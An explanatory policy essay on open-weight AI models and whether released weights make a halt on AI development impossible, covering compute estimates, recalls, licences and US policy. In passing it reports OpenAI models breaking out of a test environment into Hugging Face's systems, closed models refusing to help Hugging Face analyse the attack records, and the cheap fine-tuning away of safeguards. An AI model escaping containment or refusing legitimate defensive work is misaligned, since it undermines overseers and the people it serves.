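# Released open-weight AI models and what a halt on AI development would still have to stop

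## Weights, open release and what a halt is

Some AI companies keep their models on their own servers and sell access to them. Others, including Meta (Llama), DeepSeek (DeepSeek), Alibaba (Qwen) and Moonshot AI (Kimi), have published models for anyone to download. The download is a very large set of numbers called weights, and a model released this way is called an open-weight model. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to halt the development of more capable AI. A common reply is that it is too late for a halt, because capable models are already in public hands. Whether that reply is right depends on what a developer gives away when it publishes weights and what a halt would stop.

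### How developers make a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units with connections from each layer to the next. The strength of each connection is called a weight. To run a language model, software turns the text into numbers, multiplies them by the weights of one layer after another, and ends with a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). During training, an algorithm compares the model's predictions with the right answers and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model without the data or code used to train it.

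Pre-training comes first and gives the model its general knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes runs that last weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It says that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers of less advanced models can manage with far less. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pre-training plan based on 512 Nvidia B200 chips and about 70 days for A.X K2, a model with 688 billion weights built for the South Korean government's "sovereign AI" project. This range matters for any halt because 512 chips are much easier to hide than 100,000.

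A model fresh from pre-training continues text well but follows instructions poorly. Post-training, meaning all the training that comes afterwards, makes it usable. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the training procedure rewards the model's better attempts, using either human ratings or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. In distillation, the developer trains one model on the outputs of another.

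The resources needed for post-training vary widely. Bengio and colleagues describe it as needing moderate computation and a lot of human labour, though artificially generated data is reducing the labour. They also cite a case in which fine-tuning a DeepSeek model on another model's reasoning reportedly cost about $10,000, excluding pre-training. A large developer does much more. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the company trained separate specialist models by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then used distillation to produce the final V4 models.

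Inference is the use of a finished model, and it leaves the weights unchanged. A single answer takes only a tiny fraction of the computation that went into training the model, but a user can get better results by using more. Many models now write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers add scaffolding, which is software that supplies tools, memory or repeated attempts. Bengio and colleagues found that, since January 2025, improvements in capability had come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. This complicates a halt, because anyone who holds released weights can attempt both post-training and heavier use of computation.

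### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

When a company keeps its weights to itself, every request passes through machines it controls. The company can see what customers ask for, refuse some requests, close accounts, and replace the model for everyone at once if it finds a flaw. How much access customers get varies by company. Some offer only a chat window, some let other programs send requests, and some let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the company's servers.

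A developer that publishes the weights loses these controls. People run the model on their own or rented computers, so the developer cannot monitor what they do with it and has no account to close. The developer can publish a corrected version, but it cannot recall the existing copies, and nobody has to install the new one. Users can also fine-tune away the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, which is much harder to do through a company's server.

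Released weights still come with a licence. DeepSeek released its V4 preview under the permissive MIT licence, while Moonshot AI and Alibaba wrote their own terms for Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8. Such terms can be hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the allegation that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade. It concludes that technical access to the weights is a more pressing governance concern than the legal restrictions on them.

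Companies still have reasons to publish model weights, and the public benefits when they do. Outside researchers can examine a model closely and find its faults, and a hospital or law firm can run it without sending confidential records to anyone. Developers with little money can adapt it to languages large companies neglect.

Most developers of open-weight models publish the weights but keep the training data and much of the code, so an outsider can alter the model but cannot remake it from scratch. These models are often called "open source", but that usually overstates what the developer has shared, because open-source software comes with everything needed to rebuild it. A release of weights therefore doesn't provide the means to carry out another training run, though papers can supply some of the know-how. *DeepSeek-V4* gives the learning rates and batch sizes that the company used and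 two remedies for the instabilities that interrupted training, all of which would be useful to a competitor with enough chips.

Running a large model at a useful speed takes a good deal more hardware than storing it. Moonshot AI distributes Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, in a format that uses about four bits for each weight, so the model takes up roughly 1.4 terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive. To run it, Dell's listing of the model card, *Kimi K3*, lists a server with Nvidia B300 chips as the compatible machine. Small models need less hardware. Meta's Muse Glimmer, released in August 2026, runs on a personal computer with a single graphics card, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Meta Launches New AI Model as Zuckerberg Champions Open-weight Push* (2026).

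### The main families of released models

Developers measure a model's size in parameters, which for practical purposes means its number of weights. Most of the largest models now use a design called mixture of experts, which divides much of the network into blocks and sends each token through only a few of them. These models therefore have two sizes, the total number of parameters and the number active for each token. Kimi K3 has 896 such blocks in each of its expert layers and selects 16 for each token, along with two that it always uses. Its 2.8 trillion total parameters determine how much memory it needs, and the 104 billion active for each token largely determine how much computation it needs.

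| Family | Maker | A large release | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meta (US) | Llama 3.1, July 2024 | 405 billion, all active |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek (China) | V4-Pro, 2026 | 1.6 trillion, 49 billion active |
| Qwen | Alibaba (China) | Qwen3.8, August 2026 | 2.4 trillion, 95 billion active |
| Kimi | Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 2.8 trillion, 104 billion active |
| GLM | Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.1, 2026 | 754 billion |
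| gpt-oss | OpenAI (US) | gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | about 120 billion |

The DeepSeek and Kimi figures come from the makers' documents, and Bengio and colleagues list the gpt-oss models. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* is the source for Llama, The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* for GLM, and the Chinese technology desk 凤凰网科技's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026) for Qwen.

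Several of these makers have newer releases that are smaller or of undisclosed size. In September 2026, DeepSeek followed V4-Pro with V4.1-Flash, whose main network has 552 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the model's general abilities before post-training as comparable to those of V4-Pro. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 on September 4, and it soon had about 410,000 downloads, according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open models.

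The table leaves out many developers. The same index covers 817 models from 270 organisations, and the French company Mistral released a trillion-parameter model in October, as Stanciuc reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Companies also change their policies. Alibaba had kept its largest "Max" models closed since 2024 and released the weights of one for the first time with Qwen3.8, according to 华尔街见闻's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*. A halt would have to deal with many developers in several countries, any of which might soon release a larger model.

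### Counting the computation in a training run

Anyone who wants to limit training needs a way to say how large a training run is. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the form that computers use for fractions. Proposed treaties set their limits on training in this unit. A simple rule gives the approximate total for pre-training:

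Training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. The computer performs about two, a multiplication and an addition, to pass the token through the network, and about four more to work out how each weight should change.

DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, on 33 trillion tokens. The estimate is 6 × (4.9 × 10¹⁰) × (3.3 × 10¹³), or about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total of 1.6 trillion parameters instead would give an answer about 33 times too high. The rule leaves out, among other things, the extra computation needed for very long texts, post-training, and earlier experiments and failed runs.

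Policy papers often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training. If they averaged 40 percent of that speed, 3,000 H100s would take about three months to complete a training run the size of V4-Pro's.

By the same arithmetic, the stages need very different amounts of computation. Fine-tuning all of a downloaded copy of V4-Pro on a billion tokens, which is a lot of text for one specialised purpose, takes about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or one part in 33,000 of the original pre-training. Reinforcement learning needs more computation for each token it learns from, because the model must first generate its attempts, and a determined developer can extend it for a long time. Inference needs only the two operations per active parameter, so an answer of a thousand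 tokens from V4-Pro takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP. A limit set just below the size of V4-Pro's pre-training would cover a repeat of that run but not an ordinary fine-tune.

### Freeze, rollback and ban on uses

A "halt" to AI can refer to at least three policies, and released weights affect each differently. People who call for a halt and people who call one impossible do not always mean the same thing.

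Under a freeze, nobody builds a general AI system that is more capable than the existing ones. Those systems stay in use. The freeze applies to making new models, so keeping a copy of Kimi K3 on a hard drive or asking it to write a letter does not violate the freeze.

A rollback goes further and withdraws systems that people already have, either all of them or those above some level of ability. A closed model is technically easy to withdraw because the company can switch off its servers. With an open-weight model, everyone who holds a copy would have to delete it. Governments could remove the files from the main download sites and forbid large data centres to run them, which would reduce use considerably, but they could never be sure that they had found every copy. The argument that released weights make a *complete* rollback impossible is therefore strong.

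A ban on particular uses forbids certain applications of AI, such as impersonating people for fraud or choosing military targets, but leaves development alone. Such a ban still has a purpose when weights are open, since the law often forbids certain uses of tools that anyone can buy. But open weights make it harder to enforce, because no company sees the requests or can refuse them.

From here on, "halt" means a government-enforced freeze unless stated otherwise. The objection from released weights is less obvious against a freeze than against a rollback, because a freeze doesn't require anyone to delete anything. But it does require the released models to stay roughly as capable as they are. They start from a high level, as Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put them on average four months behind the best closed models in May 2026. Their holders can keep fine-tuning them, building better scaffolding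 around them and looking for cheaper training methods.

Whether released weights rule out a halt or only change its target depends largely on how far people can improve a released model with the computing power a halt would leave them. If they can take it well beyond today's best systems on modest hardware, a halt fails even if governments monitor every large data centre. If large gains still require many chips, governments can leave existing copies alone and target new large training runs, heavy further training of released models, and research that reduces the computing power needed for either.

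## What cannot be undone once weights are published, and what can

A government that regrets the release of a model may want to recall it, as it would a faulty car. The maker of a car writes to the owners, and most of them bring it in. For a published model, "recall" could mean any of four things:

1. Erasing the model: everyone who has a copy of the weights destroys it.
2. Withdrawing permission: the developer or a government makes it unlawful to share or use the model.
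3. Correcting the model: the developer repairs a fault, and the repaired version replaces the faulty one wherever people run it.
4. Preventing use: people may still have the file, but they cannot run it, or cannot run it on a scale that matters.

A company that keeps its weights private can do all of this quickly. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality as requests came in, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide, as Khawam recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026).

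Nobody can do that to Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI published the following month. A popular open-weight model cannot be erased, but permission, correction and use can still be partly controlled. Large-scale use is probably the easiest to limit, because running a big model takes equipment that governments can find.

### Erasing every copy

In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft published a language model called WizardLM-2, then took it down a few hours later because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. Few developers will react faster, but several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, the model had spread so far by the following week that nobody could effectively remove it from the internet.

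The year before, Meta had lost control of a model it had not released publicly. In February 2023, it announced the first LLaMA models and offered the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted the files as a torrent, a form of file sharing in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to each other, so there is no central server to shut down. Meta sent takedown notices, which made the weights a little harder to find, but copies kept circulating even though nobody outside the approved group had ever had permission to hold them.

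In May 2025, after pressure from payment companies, the image-generator sharing site Civitai announced a ban on small models built to reproduce the likeness of real people. Most of these models depicted female celebrities, and people used many of them to make sexual images without consent. Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it removed the files. Users organised on the chat service Discord, downloaded what they could and moved it to Hugging Face, and some shared a program that transferred models in batches. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* later found more than 5,000 of the banned models there.

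The archivists gave the files dull names, such as "Test model", so that a search for a celebrity would not find them. They also built a separate website where visitors could look up a deleted model by its old name, its old address or its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, two researchers at the University of Zurich, had a list of the deleted models with their hashes, and a host that wanted to remove the copies could scan for those hashes. But the scan would find only exact copies, because changing even one weight changes the hash, and fine-tuning changes a great many weights.

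Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 such models, so the copies on Hugging Face account for perhaps a tenth of them. The fate of the rest is unknown. Some are surely on private drives, and some may be gone, because a model that nobody downloaded disappears when its host deletes it.

The more holders a model has, the less likely it is that every copy will be deleted. Suppose ten people have a copy, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of deleting it when asked. The chance that no copy survives is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. With a hundred holders it falls to about 0.003 percent. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had about 410,000 early downloads. Many were probably repeats or automated, but if one in a hundred left a lasting copy, there are about 4,000 holders in many countries. The real odds are worse than this calculation implies, because people who bother to archive a model are the least likely to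 delete it.

Larger models take longer to download, which gives a developer who wants to withdraw one a little more time. At 100 megabits a second, a common speed for a home connection, K3's 1.4 terabytes take about 31 hours. A withdrawal as quick as Microsoft's would stop most home users before they had a full copy. But a data centre with a 10-gigabit connection needs only about 19 minutes, and one complete copy is enough to start distributing the model again. Erasure therefore works for models that few people wanted, but a halt on frontier AI has to deal with the most capable released models, which people copy most.

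### Withdrawing permission and correcting faults

A developer's power to withdraw permission depends on the licence. The MIT licence on DeepSeek's V4 has no clause that lets the developer cancel it. Moonshot kept more control over K3. According to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), the K3 licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. Such a term has some force against a big company with lawyers and a reputation, but very little against an anonymous user.

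Governments can withdraw permission more forcefully, at least within their own territory. The US defence budget act of December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. This was a kind of recall, though the models remained available to everyone else. It took no technical ingenuity because the Pentagon controls its own computers and can order its staff to delete files.

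Correction is harder to judge because it depends on the fault. If V4 gave wrong answers in Portuguese, most people who used it for Portuguese would gladly install a corrected version. But if the fault were that V4 helped people break into a bank's computers, anyone who wanted that help would avoid the corrected version.

Users can also undo a correction that they have installed. Stripping the safeguards from a recent Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars of computing, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that removing safeguards can sometimes take only minutes. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by early August,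 strongly supports open release but concedes that modified versions of released models are "difficult to trace or reverse".

### Having the file and running it

A copy of K3 on a hard drive does nothing by itself. To answer questions at a normal speed, a computer needs all the weights in the fast memory attached to its AI chips, since the next token may call on any part of the network. The amount of memory is easy to estimate:

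Memory for the weights, in bytes = total parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, published in April 2026, has 1 trillion parameters. At four bits each, they take up 500 gigabytes. A standard server has eight Nvidia H100 chips, usually with 80 gigabytes of memory each, for a total of 640 gigabytes. The model fits on one such server, with about 140 gigabytes left for the text it is processing. Local AI Master's *Kimi K2.6* (2026) lists eight H100s as suitable hardware.

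K3 is almost three times the size. It was the largest open-weight model yet when Moonshot released its weights on July 27, 2026, as Feng reported in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (2026). The weights take up 1.4 terabytes, and their four-bit format, which NVIDIA identifies as MXFP4, adds almost 0.1 terabytes of scaling factors. Two full servers, with sixteen H100s in total, have only 1.28 terabytes of memory, so in practice an owner of H100s would need three. A single B300 server is enough, because each of its eight chips has 288 gigabytes.

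The same calculation for other released models shows how widely the requirement varies.

| Model | Total parameters | Weights at four bits | H100s needed to hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | about 120 billion | 60 GB | 1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 754 billion | 377 GB | 5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | 10 |
| Qwen3.8 | 2.4 trillion | 1.2 TB | 15 |
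| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 TB | 18 |

These are bare minimums that leave little or no room for working memory. Storing a model at four bits per weight when its maker published it with more can also reduce its quality somewhat.

Someone willing to wait can run the model on much less hardware. Software can leave the weights on an ordinary solid-state drive and read only the parts each token needs. K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, or 52 gigabytes at four bits each, and a fast consumer drive reads about 7 gigabytes a second. Each token would then take about seven seconds, and a thousand-token answer about two hours. Keeping the most heavily used parts in the computer's main memory would speed this up somewhat. The wait might be tolerable for a single question, but an AI agent that had to write a million tokens to finish a long programming job would need almost three months.

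The hardware is therefore a serious obstacle for a hobbyist, but not for a company or a well-funded criminal group. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, the 24 chips in three servers cost $72 an hour. But anyone who rents them has to go through a cloud provider, which has their payment details and can close their account. People can run small models such as gpt-oss-120b and Muse Glimmer without a cloud provider, and no government could realistically stop them from running models of that size.

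Even fairly heavy commercial use does not take many chips. The holiday-rental company Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, and one of them summarises about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Suppose each summary took 5,000 tokens and Airbnb used the biggest Qwen model, which has 95 billion active parameters. At two operations per active parameter for each token, a day's summaries would take about 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which seven H100s could do at 40 percent of their top speed. Airbnb would still need at least 15 H100s to hold that model in memory, though it may well use a smaller model and need fewer. A government that tried to prevent use by watching for big data centres would miss a customer of this size, although it could still ask the company or its cloud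 provider.

Published weights can outlast the hardware that runs them, because their owner can copy them perfectly to a new drive before the old one fails, while AI chips that fail have to be replaced with newly made ones. Companies commonly write off their servers over five or six years. The chips often last longer, but how long they survive under constant heavy load is uncertain. If the supply of new AI chips stopped, people could keep their copies of K3 indefinitely, but the capacity to run it for millions of users would shrink over the following decade or so. Large-scale use of released models therefore depends on continued production of advanced chips, which are made in a small number of factories that are easy to find.

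But no single government controls that production. Alibaba's cloud division announced that K3 was compatible with a system built on its own Zhenwu M890 chips, and engineers have also adapted the model to Huawei's Ascend 910C, as Feng reported. Eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's V4 running on their chips the day it was released, according to Sharma. K3 would still run in China even if the United States cut off all Nvidia exports. Limiting use through hardware would require an agreement between at least the United States and China, probably with some way to track chips.

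### What a legal ban could reach

People who disagree about whether governments can ban a released model often have different kinds of recall in mind. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, quotes the technology reporter Tony Peng, who considers a ban hopeless. Peng points out that published weights spread around the world in minutes. In Peng's view, an American ban would stop law-abiding companies and researchers but not bad actors abroad, who would still download the files.

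MacCarthy thinks banning open-weight models as a class would be a terrible idea, but he wants a mandatory safety review for all powerful models, open or closed, and a ban on those that fail it. In reply to Peng's objection, he says that laws against guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material also fail to stop everyone, and governments keep them because they reduce the harm. He also says bad actors would need a platform such as Hugging Face to get the weights, or a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run them, and US law applies to all of these. A ban would drive a dangerous model underground, where ordinary companies would not want to use it.

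MacCarthy overstates how much people depend on those companies. The first LLaMA models spread by torrent, and whoever already has a copy needs no platform. His argument is much stronger for big models than for small ones, because someone with the K3 file still needs the equivalent of 18 H100s to run it, and most people who need that many chips rent them. Peng is right that a ban cannot erase a model, but it could still make a large one inconvenient, legally risky and much less common, as MacCarthy argues.

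The large hosts are the easiest for a halt to reach. Hugging Face could remove a model from its site the same day, and a cloud company could forbid its customers to run it. Much of the present use goes through such businesses. In October 2026, the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which programs send requests to many models, were all Chinese, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

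Ordinary companies would mostly obey a ban, but complying might take months, and regulators would have trouble checking. The food delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators that it had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, part of a larger system, could take six months. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had a contract with a Chinese developer or had paid one, so, as IANS notes, a regulator who looked at spending would learn little about how widely American firms use these models. The House Homeland Security Committee adds that a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing its origin. Buyers of that product may not know that they are using a banned model.

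No ordinary law can reach private copies. A ban also does little to deter people who already intend to commit a serious crime. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly using a Chinese security-testing tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Bank intrusion was already illegal, so an extra penalty for possessing the model would hardly have mattered to the attacker.

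Servers abroad are out of reach for a different reason: they are under another government's law. MacCarthy regards this as the real enforcement problem and proposes cooperating with China on a short list of shared dangers. Diplomatic pressure can sometimes substitute for law. In 2025 Malaysia announced a national AI service that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under pressure from the United States, according to Sharma. But that project was public, and the government behind it cared about relations with Washington. The same pressure would not work on a private firm that kept quiet about its servers, or on China.

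### How the United States has treated published weights

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the first US export controls on model weights. Companies would need a licence to send certain closed weights abroad if training the model had taken more than 10²⁶ operations, about ten times as many as DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro. The rule exempted all published weights. It also exempted closed models that were less capable than the best open-weight model. The administration reasoned that nobody would bother to obtain a weaker model illegally when a better one was free. Each stronger open release would therefore have exempted more closed models.

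The Commerce Department judged that the economic and social benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks at the time. The exemption also makes practical sense, since an export licence is useful only while the foreign buyer doesn't already have what is being exported. The rule was never really tested, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind it.

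The question came up again with Kimi K3. Officials had already considered several restrictions on Chinese models in 2025. One was an executive order that would have let American companies host the models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach (Axios, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Another was to put several Chinese AI developers on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to export to. In June 2026, an interagency panel approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

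K3's success revived these plans in July. Putting a developer on the Entity List would effectively cut off American access to its models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The case of Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models and the Z.ai brand, gives reason to doubt this, because Zhipu is already on the list and its weights are still public. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools by itself, at a level comparable to a model that had been too dangerous for general release five months earlier. A listing mainly restricts what Americans may supply to the company. It can slow work on the company's next model by making chips harder to get, but it does not remove the copies of earlier models that people have already downloaded.

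Officials also discussed sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to The Decoder's summary of reporting by *The New York Times*. Either might have affected large-scale use more than a listing. After an outcry from Silicon Valley, the administration instead turned to making American models more competitive.

Those who wanted restrictions had a serious case. The House committees compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to spend about $5 billion to remove it. The committees expect models to be a worse problem because they are harder for an inspector to find than a radio on a tower. They also argue that the Chinese developers made part of their progress by harvesting the outputs of American models, and that the cyber abilities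 now available are dangerous in themselves.

The opponents' best evidence came from a security incident in July, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the records of the attack, commercial closed models refused on security grounds, so it used open-weight models on its own machines, as Axios reported in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). A ban that worked mainly on law-abiding organisations would have denied Hugging Face those models. An article on Just Security, a legal and policy site, argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which defeats the purpose of open release, and would do little about domestic misuse.

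Some of the positions follow commercial interest, though that doesn't make either side's arguments wrong. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models themselves, while Anthropic, which did not sign the industry's letter, sells access to closed models. The experts disagree less than the companies do about what a ban can do. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC, as quoted by Slashdot, that a ban on China's open models is "ultimately impossible" but that the government could bar its agencies and contractors from using them. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* also rejects both a ban and inaction, and asks the government to test the models before deciding what to restrict.

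A ban on downloading published weights may also be unlawful in the United States, according to Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, which is why every restriction that Congress has passed works through the government's own purchasing. American courts have sometimes treated computer code as protected speech, so a ban on receiving published files would invite a challenge on that ground. Other countries have different constitutions, so this limits the US government more than others.

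By mid-October, the US administration had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over the copying of American models, as Zhou noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). Its safety framework for new AI models applies before release and explicitly excludes open models that have already been released. China's commerce ministry objected even to the prospect of tougher measures, saying in October that it firmly opposed US sanctions on Chinese AI companies, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

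The proposals of November 2026 were milder. ChinaTechNews reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) that the administration was considering a rule requiring companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. According to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), the House committees recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. They also asked for an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which would make hidden use easier to find.

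The administration was firmer about hardware. In the same month it issued new rules to restrict remote access to advanced American chips and servers. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes the rules as a move against China's indirect use of American technology. With remote access, a company can rent chips in another country without importing them. A cloud provider can refuse such a customer whether the customer wants to run a released model or train a new one.

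## The argument that released models make a halt pointless

No government can recover every copy of Kimi K3, although several governments together could make it hard to run K3 on a large scale. Some opponents of a halt think the surviving copies settle the matter. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Nobody can withdraw the models that developers have already released.
2. Those models can already do the harm that supporters of a halt want to prevent, or people can cheaply modify them until they can.
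3. A halt that leaves that harm possible is not worth its cost.
4. Therefore it is too late to halt.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true and "that harm" means the same thing throughout. Premise 1 is true of any model that many people wanted. The other two are more doubtful, because people who make this argument usually have hacking in mind, while many supporters of a halt fear something else more.

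### The Free Beacon, Mallaby and the attack on Taiwan

*The Perils of Pausing AI*, an August 2026 opinion article in the Washington Free Beacon, makes the argument bluntly. Senator Bernie Sanders had demanded that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta pause AI development, and he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez were promoting a bill to ban the construction of more AI computing capacity in the United States. The article replied that the "pausers" were "already too late", because Chinese hackers had used an automated system built on open-weight models against Taiwanese government websites.

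The article raises two other objections that supporters of a halt would have to answer even if no model weights had been released. The Free Beacon doubts that an AI treaty similar to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would work, because four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since that treaty. It also warns against "unilateral disarmament", which is a fair worry about a purely American pause but not about one that China joins.

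The article borrows its warning about open weights from Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations and biographer of DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis. Mallaby had warned that "follower labs" could build hacking systems on open-weight models, and that nobody could then stop the people who had them. But his conclusion is nearly the opposite of the Free Beacon's. He explained his view in an interview recorded in June 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*. When attackers in Mexico used Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to steal data, the companies ended the attack by cutting them off, but an open-weight model has no such "kill switch".

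Mallaby put China about eight months behind the United States and expected it to release a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. He wanted the United States to negotiate a joint limit with China before that happened, and was willing to relax American chip controls somewhat in return. He thought governments could regulate new models because companies train them on clusters of chips that are "massive, visible, and regulatable".

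The Free Beacon argues that the Taiwan attack proved Mallaby wrong about negotiation. The reported hacking ability of Zhipu's September model supports part of its case, because it is probably too late for a deal to keep that level of ability from the public. A deal on more capable models is still possible, and Mallaby's point about training clusters is as strong as it was in June.

The attack was serious, though perhaps less automated than the headlines suggested. According to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026), Taiwan's digital ministry traced it to an "overseas source", without naming China, and said the hackers had combined manual work with AI agents. The Israeli security company Dream, which recovered the agents' working files, says that over four days the agents extracted scores of officials' passwords, stole personnel records from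 the justice ministry and scanned the nuclear safety agency for weaknesses. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* describes the tool as fully autonomous and fully open source, but Cris Thomas, a security researcher at Semgrep, told Reuters that a capable human operator had still chosen the target and set the objective.

### The same objection in 2023

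People were already making this argument when released models were far weaker. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, objected on Twitter that the pause "does nothing to address" the dangers of the apps and plug-ins that developers were building on existing models, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Is the letter calling for a pause on AI an impossible ask?*

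He and his colleague Sayash Kapoor made the case at greater length in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published on AI Snake Oil. They expected new risks to come mainly from connecting models to other software, rather than from making the models bigger. They noted that a four-gigabyte model based on Meta's LLaMA was in the same class as GPT-3 and ran on a 2020 MacBook Air. They called containing such models "a non-starter" because the models were easy to distribute and ran on consumer hardware. They preferred to regulate applications through product safety and consumer protection law.

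Critics of a pause were right that it would not address the harms they cared about most. A pause on training doesn't compensate an artist whose work a company has used, or fix a chatbot that leaks personal data. But the LLaMA copies already on people's laptops were a poor reason to think a halt pointless, because the models that worry security agencies today came from later training runs. A six-month pause would only have delayed those runs. A lasting halt in 2023 would have left the LLaMA copies in place, but it probably would have prevented most of the later models.

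Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who had signed the letter, responded in the Fast Company article to the general claim that it is too late. "Is it too late to do something about climate?" he asked. He said governments should have acted 30 years ago, and that further delay makes the job harder and the damage greater. He also compared AI to nuclear weapons, on which countries with bad relations have still made treaties because they found it in their interest.

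Bengio's climate analogy is a good reply to premise 3. Carbon dioxide already in the air is hard to remove, but each further tonne does more damage, so stopping late is better than never stopping. The analogy answers premise 2 less well, because old carbon dioxide stays as it is, whereas someone with a copy of K3 can try to make it more dangerous. It works for AI only if such efforts achieve little without the kind of computing that a halt would stop.

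### Hacking and superintelligence

Premise 2 is persuasive when applied to hacking. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that in July the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that routine crime doesn't need the best model. A hacker in Addis Ababa, careless enough to leave his own résumé on the server he was attacking from, broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6 on his own hardware.

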